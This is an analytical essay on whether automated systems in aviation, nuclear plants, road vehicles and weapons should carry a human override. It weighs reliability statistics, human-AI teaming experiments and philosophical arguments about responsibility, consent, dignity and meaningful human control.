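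Perfect reliability is also too high a threshold if the aim is to reduce harm. Automation that errs less often than a person prevents accidents even if it is imperfect, and testing could not confirm that a complex system was perfect. Taken literally, the principle would keep people in control of complicated tasks indefinitely. It would also leave no place for override as a backup, because people would either be in control already or be supervising automation that never needs correcting. The principle is therefore a proposal to avoid depending on h at all. Airlines instead use imperfect automation with pilots as a backup, and flying became much safer as flight decks became more automated, although engines, training and air traffic control also improved.

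### People and AI working together

Many people hold that a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death, because only a human can bear responsibility for it. In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) ask what is lost if the machine is more reliable. They report an experiment on recognizing objects in road traffic under time pressure. People worked alone, or gave their own answer first and reconsidered if an AI system disagreed ("human first"), or checked objects that the AI had already marked ("AI first"). The table shows the error rates, along with the figure Söffker and Shyshova give for the AI alone.

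| Time limit | Human only | Human first | AI first | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20% | no figure | no figure | 11% |
| 6 seconds | 15% | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| 8 seconds | 15% | 28% | 19% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 30% | 18% | 11% |

A summary table in the paper gives average error rates of 19.8% for human first and 30.1% for AI first, but these figures appear to be swapped. The rates above average 30% for human first and about 20% for AI first, and the paper's counts, from 3,390 recognitions in each condition, come to 32% and 20%. The paper's discussion also describes human first as less reliable.

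A bigger problem is that the figure for the AI alone and the people's error rate measure different things. The people's error rate is the share of their answers that were wrong. The AI's figure is one minus its mean average precision, which was 88.7%. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision combines the two across all the confidence levels at which the system could report an object, and mean average precision averages the result over the types of object. A mean average precision of 88.7% therefore does not imply that the AI gets 11.3% of objects wrong.

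The counts suggest that the AI made many more errors than the published comparison implies. In the AI-first condition, people correctly changed the AI's answer 496 times, so the AI had presumably been wrong each time. They also accepted 295 wrong answers, which brings the AI's errors to at least 791 in 3,390 recognitions, or 23%. People also made 386 wrong changes, which together with the 295 accepted errors gives a final error rate of 20%. If the counts are what their labels indicate, human checking slightly reduced the number of errors, whereas the published comparison implies that it nearly doubled them. About 56% of the changes were right, slightly above the 50% needed to justify overriding the AI when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

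People working alone made errors 15% of the time with eight seconds and 38% with ten, which is also puzzling. Söffker and Shyshova suggest that too much time makes people less reliable, but errors did not rise this way in the AI-first condition, so a difference in the images or the participants may also explain the result. At six and eight seconds, people did better alone than with the AI in either arrangement. The experiment raises doubts about whether adding an AI helps people, but it is weak evidence that they should leave the decision to the AI. Nor can it be used to estimate h for certified automation, because this AI was wrong often enough to keep people looking for errors.

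Much more evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. As summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect.

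The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers far more experiments and has a similar result. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

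Without an override, the automation acts alone, so the relevant comparison is with the automation alone. That comparison counts against override wherever the automation is better than the person, as certified automation often is at its normal task. However, people in these experiments usually decide every case with the AI's advice in front of them. Someone with an override leaves the automation alone until something looks wrong, which gives them fewer chances to spoil a correct decision. The loss may therefore be smaller in a cockpit or control room, though we cannot tell from the meta-analysis by how much.

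Supporters of override could also object that people are there for unusual cases, which averages hide. *Confirmation bias* describes a direct test of this by Liu and colleagues (2021), who gave teams of people and AI systems three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams still did no better than the AI alone. These tasks are very different from handling an engine failure at 30,000 feet, but people who rely on human adaptability need evidence of it in the task at hand.

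### Why testing cannot confirm very rare failures

A common requirement for airliners is that a system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure for each such system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

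It is difficult to show that a system meets the requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running together, a test would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

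Testers might hope to learn enough from a shorter test with no failures. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what such a test is worth to someone who knows nothing else about the software. If it has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

T ÷ (T + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a 1 in 10 chance of another 9,000, and about a 1 in a million chance of another billion. To have an even chance of another billion, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

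Other kinds of evidence help, but not by enough. Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A developer's good record is also limited evidence. If all ten of a developer's past projects met the target, the same kind of calculation still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not. Mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, and the methods have improved a great deal since 1993, but the specification itself may be wrong about the real world. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all these sources still left a gap, often of several orders of magnitude.

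The limit differs between systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could pass the same test in about 16 months if testers fed it ten inputs a second. Flight control software already handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests cannot be sped up much. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later accepted, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but recognizes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

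The same arithmetic applies to an owner who wants to remove an override because the automation has become very reliable. In the favorable worked example, the person catches 80% of errors and makes one wrongful override in ten million operations. The override reduces accidents unless the automation makes fewer than about 1.25 errors in ten million operations. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the owner would need 24 million operations without an error, which would take 240 years at 100,000 operations a year.

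### A person as a different kind of backup

When engineers cannot prove that a component is reliable, they often add another that fails for different reasons. If automation makes one error in a million operations and a person misses a fifth of those errors, two errors in ten million operations get through. That rate is too low to measure directly, but the two figures used to calculate it are easier to estimate.

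Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for software, where designers sometimes have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. A test lasting 100 years would probably miss shared failures that occurred once in ten million hours.

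Versions built by separate teams can fail together because the teams sometimes make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next version is also more likely to fail on it.

A person differs from a program more than two programs differ from each other. A pilot can look out of the window, feel a vibration, ask a controller for help or decide not to trust an instrument. But a situation the automation can't handle may be hard for the pilot too. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, flying by hand at night with unreliable speed readings, stalled the aircraft. Young and Stanton attribute the accident to a mismatch between the crew's understanding of the situation and the automated systems' representation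 of it.

The road-image experiment gives a rough idea of how much people and AI share errors. In the human-first condition, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, and in 9% of cases the two agreed and were wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the published error rates of 22% and 11% would have made both wrong in about 2.5% of cases, or about 5% even if the AI's real error rate was 23%. The share was also 9% when the AI answered first, so deference cannot fully explain the overlap. Some images were probably hard to read. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes a term for the correlation between human and machine errors in its model of teamwork.

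The overlap is greatest when the person and the automation rely on the same faulty information. In one of the experiments that Gawron reviewed, pilots took between 1 and 5 seconds to respond when a fault rolled the aircraft sharply. They took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes when the fault was a slow drift in the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level and which they would normally use to detect a problem.

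This can greatly reduce h. Suppose that pilots catch 95% of the automation's errors when their displays are correct, but only 10% when a faulty sensor misleads both them and the automation. If half the errors come from such a sensor, h is about 0.53. If 90% do, h is about 0.19, even though the pilots are just as skilled. A separate instrument might then save more lives than extra training. Bainbridge mentions a proposal of this kind for process plants, in which operators would get the most important readings from displays wired directly to the plant, and only the finer detail from the computer.

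### What ignorance justifies

Someone arguing from precaution could take all this as support, because nobody can show that automation is reliable enough to do without a person. The obvious reply is that nobody can show people are reliable enough to be given an override either. The calculation can test this reply.

In the unfavorable worked example, the override adds two accidents in ten million operations. However, the error rate of new automation is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than the original estimate, it averages about five times that estimate, and the override then avoids about 30 accidents on average.

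If the rate of wrongful overrides is equally uncertain, its average also rises about fivefold, and the override adds about ten accidents. The reply is then correct, because the uncertainty multiplies the expected gain and the expected loss by the same factor. A precautionary argument holds only if there is some reason to think that the automation's errors are harder to predict than the person's.

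Not knowing the error rates is often a reason to allow an override when the automation is new. New automation has no record, and any design fault is present in every copy, while people may have used the same kind of control on similar machines for decades. This reason no longer applies when the automation has a long record and the control or display is new. The harm from a wrongful override also matters. If it is slight, as with most emergency stops, designers have little need to know how often wrongful overrides occur. Uncertainty about the rates is therefore a good argument for a stop button on a new packaging machine, but a poor one for letting pilots overpower a proven stick pusher.

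Uncertainty can also favor a fixed rule over separate estimates for each design. Suppose an override would prevent five accidents in each of eight designs and cause five in each of two others. A rule that requires the override in all ten prevents a net 30 accidents. A regulator who judges each design separately and is right 70% of the time prevents only 25 on average, because wrongly rejecting useful overrides loses more than correctly rejecting harmful ones saves. Separate judgments do better than the rule only if they are right more than 80% of the time, which is the share of designs that the rule gets right.

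Estimates that differ by a factor of 10 between competent analysts may well be too imprecise to decide whether a system needs a human override. An applicant who would save money by leaving out the override can also choose the most convenient of several defensible figures. Regulators don't know exactly how often a rule is right either, but they can learn this from experience with a class of machines, which is easier than predicting how one new design will behave.

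By the same reasoning, the rule must give way to evidence about a particular design once that evidence is more reliable. Useful evidence would include a log of every intervention, with an analysis of what would have happened without it. Large fleets can collect such evidence quickly. The small fleet would need 240 years to complete the 24 million operations, but a fleet with 100 million operations a year would need about three months. A rule for road vehicles might therefore need review every few years, while one for reactors could reasonably last for decades.

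Software updates complicate this, because a record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and that running the new version for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. Regulators who cannot wait that long could set a less demanding requirement for the start of a system's life and openly accept a risk, instead of claiming more than the evidence can support. Littlewood and Strigini raised this option again in 2011.

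## Reasons of principle for keeping a person in control

If evidence shows that an override causes more deaths than it prevents, anyone who still wants to require it needs an argument that does not depend on safety. Philosophers have developed several, mostly while writing about weapons that choose their own targets. Those weapons differ from the systems in a cockpit or control room, and the philosophers sometimes wanted remedies other than an override, so it is not obvious which of their arguments would justify requiring one there.

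### Responsibility for grave harm

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while in use can change its behavior in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
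3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Ordinary machines leave no such gap, because the manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do and so hands over control of it. People who burn down their house with a candle are to blame unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and any machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some mistakes.

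This argument gives little support to human override of most certified automation. The software that pitched the Qantas Airbus down did not learn in flight, and Matthias accepts that programmers are responsible for errors in instructions they wrote themselves. Matthias does not recommend a human supervisor for machines that do learn, either. People cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or that handles too many variables too quickly, such as the computer that controls a nuclear plant. Matthias concludes that law and moral practice will have to change, since people will not give up such machines.

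Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, went further, concluding that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war. Sparrow argues that someone must be able to answer for every death in war, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin". Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers cannot answer for the attack if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine made a choice they could not have predicted. The officer who sent the aircraft did not control its choice. The machine cannot answer for it either, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

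One objection is that officers who send an autonomous weapon accept the risk and so are responsible for what it does, just as officers who fire long-range artillery are responsible if a shell lands off target. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon makes a choice, unlike a shell that misses, and that it is unfair to punish someone for a choice they did not control.

The reply is persuasive about punishment but less so about other kinds of responsibility. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, separates being open to blame from being able to explain and justify what happened. A manufacturer can explain why its machine failed, and compensate the victims, even if no individual deserves punishment. The law already allows for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability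 requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, goes further and argues that autonomous weapons leave human responsibility intact and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

The argument from responsibility supports a human override only if the person who answers for the harm must also be the one at the controls. Sparrow grants that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to abandon such a rule as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies attack the radio links. Even a fighter pilot who makes the final decision may not be fully responsible for it if an AI system misidentified the target.

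In the unfavorable worked example, the override raises the number of accidents in ten million operations from ten to 12, and wrongful overrides cause ten of the 12. If, as this premise holds, only a person at the controls could answer for an accident, the choice would be between ten accidents for which nobody answers and 12 for which somebody might. Someone could consistently prefer the 12, so proof that the override leads to more deaths would not refute the argument. However, they would be accepting two more accidents to have someone to blame, mostly for harm that the override made possible. It is hard to see why passengers should agree to this when a manufacturer or an airline could answer for the original ten. In most civil uses, then, the demand for responsibility can be met by an accountable person or company without an override.

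### The moral crumple zone

Giving someone an override can also cause them to be blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for a human operator who is blamed for a failure over which they had little control. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

The operators at Three Mile Island shut off cooling pumps that the automatic system had started, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. A journalist later said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. That may be true, but the operators had misleading instruments and a plant that others had maintained badly. Managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters, and a maintenance test two days earlier had left valves closed, with no indicator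 of this in the control room.

Elish argues that certification can make such blame almost automatic. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, as it did on Air France flight 447, the autopilot has still met its certification standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

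The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. Uber's software misclassified a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever that software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking down until just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Police later reported that she had been streaming a television show, so she may have deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had turned off emergency braking that could have stopped the car.

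Elish contrasts these accidents with those of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known cases in the 1980s. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians could not know that anything was wrong, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish adds that the press learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. One case cannot show whether the misleading display or the timing of the press coverage mattered more, but it does suggest that a manufacturer can be blamed more easily when no operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

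Supporters of override can reply that all this counts only against nominal overrides. If operators have enough time, information and training, they have the control that Matthias's first premise requires, and it is fair to hold them responsible. The reply is sound, but it limits the argument to operators who meet those conditions. Where people seldom recognize the automation's errors in time, so that h is low, it would be unjust to blame them for missing one, and responsibility is therefore no reason to give them an override.

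The prospect of blame also affects how people use an override. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, asked whether doctors and pilots should be able to overrule machines, and warned that it is "a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong". An operator who expects more blame for wrongly overriding the machine than for missing its error will hesitate, which reduces both h and f, while one who expects the reverse will intervene too readily. A rule meant only to assign responsibility can therefore change the number of accidents.

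### Consent and the distribution of risk

Another argument is that people have claims against anyone who exposes them to a risk, and that reducing the total harm does not cancel those claims. Removing an override lowers the risk for some people and may raise it for others, usually without anyone asking them. Those who end up worse off are therefore owed a justification, even if fewer people die overall.

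Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, hold that engineers must explicitly justify any transfer of risk from some people to others, even when overall risk falls. They imagine an autonomous vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Compulsory vaccination raises the same issue because it saves many lives but harms a few vulnerable people.

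Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be outweighed if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. This exception allows for driving, which would be impossible if everyone exposed to a risk could veto it. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them also benefits from being able to drive.

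By this standard, the argument often doesn't support an override. Suppose that a million passengers share a risk equally and that removing the override lowers it. Neither the victims of the automation's errors nor the victims of wrongful overrides consented to them. Nobody knows in advance which group they might be in, so every passenger has reason to prefer the design with fewer accidents. In this case, the appeal to consent gives no reason for an override apart from its effect on safety.

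The result can change when some people face more risk than others. Suppose automated vehicles endanger a million people, 20,000 of whom use wheelchairs that the automation often fails to recognize. Without an override, the vehicles kill 10 people a year, including 5 wheelchair users. With an override, they kill 12, including only 1 wheelchair user.

| | Deaths a year | Yearly risk to a wheelchair user | Yearly risk to anyone else |
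|---|---|---|---|
| Without override | 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 196,000 |
| With override | 12 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 89,000 |

Wheelchair users could reasonably demand the override, even though it results in two more deaths a year, because without it they bear about 50 times the risk that others do. But their claim is to a fairer share of the risk, which a better sensor would provide just as well, so the override is justified only until such a sensor is available.

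Some people want control of their own fate as well as a fair share of risk. This desire justifies an override most strongly when only the person overriding the system would suffer the consequences. A person driving alone on a private track can insist on being able to take the wheel from a car that drives better than they do, just as a patient can refuse a treatment that would probably save them. A pilot with 300 passengers cannot use this argument, because the pilot would also be deciding the passengers' fate.

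Giving the pilot an override does not give airline passengers any more control, because they cannot use it themselves. They may still prefer to fly with a pilot who can overrule the aircraft, even if they know that it is riskier. Respect for their choice would be a reason to let airlines offer such flights, but not to require an override on every flight, since that would impose the extra risk on passengers who would rather have the safer aircraft. A stop button in a driverless taxi does give the passenger more control, although stopping suddenly may endanger people in other vehicles.

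Bystanders have chosen neither the machine nor the person in charge of it, so they have reason to want that person to have an override only if it makes them safer. Someone who lives under a flight path would want the pilot to have one if it made a crash less likely, but a pedestrian would not want a drunk driver to have one. An emergency stop that anyone standing beside a machine can press gives bystanders some control, but few fast-moving machines could safely have one. Where there is no such stop, bystanders can reasonably demand that the risk be low and fairly shared, and that someone tell them about it. Menon and Alexander point out that people exposed to autonomous systems often do not know the principles by which these systems behave, and suggest that in some fields certification should include an explanation of them.

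### Dignity and autonomous weapons

Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See as one of them. We can set out the argument in this way:

1. A decision to kill someone respects that person's dignity only if whoever makes it can grasp what the person stands to lose.
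2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. A machine should therefore never make such a decision, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes to Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser the related argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Both arguments would hold even if machines were more accurate, the possibility Heyns raised at the United Nations.

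The strongest objection concerns the people whom greater accuracy would save. If soldiers would kill 15 civilians by mistake in some operation and machines would kill ten, then using soldiers means that five more civilians die. The civilians killed gain little from the soldiers' moral understanding, because the soldiers mistook them for someone else. Müller expects that autonomous weapons would probably reduce human suffering overall.

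Defenders of the argument can reply that the ethics of war already rules out some methods, however useful they are. Sparrow gives the example of anti-personnel mines, which are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. The example shows that the objection applies to more than computers, but also that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough, since the soldier who lays a mine understands what death is. *Robots and respect* (2016), a later paper by Sparrow, returns to the subject and also considers the ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in specific circumstances.

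*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the argument about right reasons and Sparrow's argument about responsibility, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One could defend that conclusion by denying that the weapon decides anything. If it only applies rules that people wrote, people who can grasp what is at stake made the decision when they wrote the rules and chose to send the weapon. This is plausible for a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles, but less plausible for one that has to determine whether a man carrying a shovel is a combatant, because its rules may settle very little about him.

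If the dignity argument is sound, it requires more than an override. If a weapon attacked unless its operator vetoed it, a distracted operator might not decide at all, and the weapon would kill someone without anyone having thought about it. The argument therefore requires a person to approve the attack in advance, even if more people die as a result.

It applies, however, only to decisions that someone should die, or that one person should die instead of another, so it has no bearing on a stick pusher or a reactor's shutdown system. It does apply to withdrawing life support, a decision that a person usually has time to make. The nearest case in transport is a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody. A driver with one second to react hardly decides anything, whereas the people who write the car's rules have months to think. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a related point at the National Academy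 of Engineering forum when he called programmed decisions premeditated and said that law and ethics treat them differently from unpremeditated ones. Ito cited a German ethics commission that concluded in 2017 that cars should not choose between people by age or other attributes. Its members could grasp what was at stake, and a car can follow their conclusion without giving anyone an override.

Governments have begun to turn this debate into rules. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. The talks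 took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations on a treaty.

Before the meeting, seven countries had proposed negotiating rules against machines that kill "without human control or accountability", as ABC News put it. The drafters will have to decide whether to require both control and accountability. Making a named commander answer for each weapon would provide accountability without letting anyone stop an attack. If a person had to approve each target, the rule would provide control, but it might be unfair to hold that person accountable if the weapon had supplied all the information.

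### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often describe their aim as "meaningful human control", because they think that the mere presence of a person is not enough. Critics complained that nobody had said exactly what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions:

- **Tracking:** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
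- **Tracing:** At least one person who helps to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A system satisfies the tracking condition only if it would still have behaved correctly had the relevant facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in it. The program classified new pictures well, but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An automated system with an excellent record may likewise depend on something that merely happened to be true throughout its testing.

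A system can meet both conditions without an override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that if an automated vehicle cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, giving it a separate lane may keep it under meaningful human control, because the lane keeps them out of its way. Nobody in the vehicle has to be able to take over. If an engineer understands the vehicle's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does, the system also meets the tracing condition.

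They also argue that a person can be responsible for an outcome that they could no longer prevent. Drunk drivers are responsible for a crash even if they could not have avoided it, because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots are supposed to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do their duty. A pilot who neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it. If the pilot did check properly, the designers, inspectors or mechanics may be responsible instead. This weakens the premise that only someone at the controls can be responsible for an accident.

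A system with an override can also fail both conditions. An operator who intervenes whenever a warning light comes on is responding to the light, whether or not there is a good reason to intervene. The operators at Three Mile Island would have left the pumps on if they had known the core's condition, so overriding the automatic system made the plant less responsive to their own reasons. Tracing fails when programmers understand a machine's limits but think its users are responsible for it, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Kozlovski uses the Uber crash to argue that naming a responsible person is not enough, because that person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act.

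Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the two conditions leave room for disagreement about whose reasons a system should follow and how reliably it must follow them. They also accept that an army could meet both conditions while committing a crime, if a commander knowingly used an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. Meaningful control would then make the commander culpable for the attack without protecting its victims.

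Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons may not favor any single option. For example, surgery might give a patient a better chance of a cure while radiotherapy would leave them with fewer lasting effects, with neither better overall. A system that picked one would be making a choice that the reasons don't determine. This is a good argument for letting the patient choose, and doing so causes no extra deaths if neither treatment is better. However, the argument has little force in an emergency in which one action would save everyone and the other would kill them.

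If an override were proven to cause more deaths than it prevents, the tracking condition would usually count against the override, because preventing deaths is one of the main reasons the system is supposed to follow. The condition would favor an override where a person can recognize something important that the automation cannot, such as people on the only clear stretch of road during a forced landing. But in aircraft and reactors the important reasons are nearly always about who might be hurt, so this is mostly a claim about safety. Designers could also meet the condition by improving the automation or restricting where it operates. The tracing condition does not depend on the number of deaths, but an engineer on the ground who understands the system and answers for it can satisfy it as well as a pilot can.

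## Whether a principle can be written into the calculation

An economist could reply that the arguments from responsibility, consent and dignity only describe benefits that the analyst left out. If people value having a person in control, an analysis that covers only deaths and money is incomplete. Once the analyst assigns a value to control, the dispute over principle becomes a dispute about how large that value should be.

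The unfavorable worked example is a good test of this reply because the override there makes the system less safe, raising expected deaths from 4 to 4.8 over the fleet's two million operations in 20 years. To justify the override, an analyst has to find a value for control that outweighs the 0.8 additional expected deaths. The override's defenders also have to agree that this value represents their principle.

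### A price on control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people will give up to make a decision themselves. Pairs of participants played a game for money, in which a principal could keep the right to decide or pass it to an agent. Whoever held the right chose between two projects and decided how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over the right.

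At exactly that level of effort, the principal should find keeping the right and handing it over equally attractive. Each option is then a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later, the same people put a cash value on both lotteries without having to decide who would hold the right. Anyone who cared only about money would value the two equally. On average, participants valued the lottery from handing over the right about 17% more highly, so they had demanded that much extra before letting someone else decide. A large majority placed some value on the right itself.

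This is good evidence that control can be worth something apart from its results, but it has little bearing on overrides. The principals were deciding mainly about their own earnings, and nobody could get hurt. The premium also reflects only what control is worth to the person who holds it. A pilot may enjoy having the final say, but the 300 people in the cabin don't benefit from that enjoyment. The experiment also gives no basis for converting a percentage of a cash prize into lives. If it did, and people would accept 17% more deaths to keep control, the override in the worked example would narrowly fail, because it adds 20%.

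An analyst could instead ask how much the people affected would have to value control for the override to pass. At £2 million each, 0.8 deaths cost £1.6 million, or 80p per operation. That is the threshold if the owner has already paid for the hardware. If the owner still has to spend the £20 million, the threshold is £10.80 per operation. Neither sum is absurd, and passengers might well say in a survey that they would pay either.

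It would be hard to know what passengers were paying for. Most probably assume that a pilot who can take over makes the flight safer, so their answers would include a safety benefit that does not exist in this case. Bartling and colleagues avoided this problem by valuing the lotteries separately. Passengers in a survey would have to be told that the override slightly raises their risk of dying, and they would have to believe it.

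Putting a price on the override also makes people's claims to it depend on how much they would pay. If each of the other 980,000 people would pay £10 to be rid of the override, the 20,000 wheelchair users whom the automation often failed to recognize would each have to value it at more than £490 to outweigh them. But their complaint that they bore about 50 times the risk of everyone else is no weaker if they cannot afford that much. A price works well for valuing control that people merely like having, but not for deciding what some people may impose on others.

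### Counting lost control as a bad outcome

The analyst could declare that losing human control is bad in itself and rank outcomes accordingly, instead of asking what people would pay. Philosophers call this consequentializing. Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best outcome. To turn a rival theory into a version of consequentialism, the philosopher James Dreier takes whatever counts against an action in that theory and treats it as a bad feature of the outcome. If a theory forbids breaking promises, then in the new version a broken promise makes an outcome worse.

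For the fleet, the analyst might decide that 20 years without an override is as bad as one death. The override is then the better choice, because it adds only 0.8 deaths.

Douglas Portmore, another philosopher, hopes to use the method to keep what is attractive about consequentialism without its most repugnant verdicts. He holds that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer, which need not be the one a bystander would prefer. Brown (2011) shows in *Consequentialize This* that the method has limits, at least if everyone is meant to maximize the same good. It does not work for three kinds of theory, and a principle of human control could easily belong to any of them.

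Some principles give different people different aims. A regulator might be able to keep two cars without an override off the road only by approving a third. A regulator who must never approve such a car has to refuse. But if lost control is simply a bad outcome, the regulator should approve the third car, because one such car is better than two. Portmore's approach lets the regulator rank their own approval as worse than having the other two cars on the road. Brown replies that different people are then maximizing different things. A safety authority would have trouble using such a ranking, since it normally expects a cost-benefit analysis to give the same result whoever carries it out.

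Absolute principles can also forbid every available option. If it were always wrong to deny a pilot control, any design would be wrong when two pilots push their sticks in opposite directions, because the aircraft cannot obey both. By contrast, a complete ranking of a finite set of options always puts at least one at the top. Brown counts this in favor of consequentialism, because he finds such dilemmas implausible.

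The remaining difficulty affects rules that accept anything close enough to the best. Suppose a regulator accepts any design that saves at least 80% as many lives as the safest one available. Design A saves 100 lives and design B, which gives the pilot more control, saves 80. Both are acceptable if the only other design saves 60. If the other design saves 120, the minimum rises to 96, so A is still acceptable but B is not. No fixed ranking of A and B can produce both results. If the two were equally good, the regulator would never accept one and reject the other, and if A were better, the regulator would never accept B while A was available.

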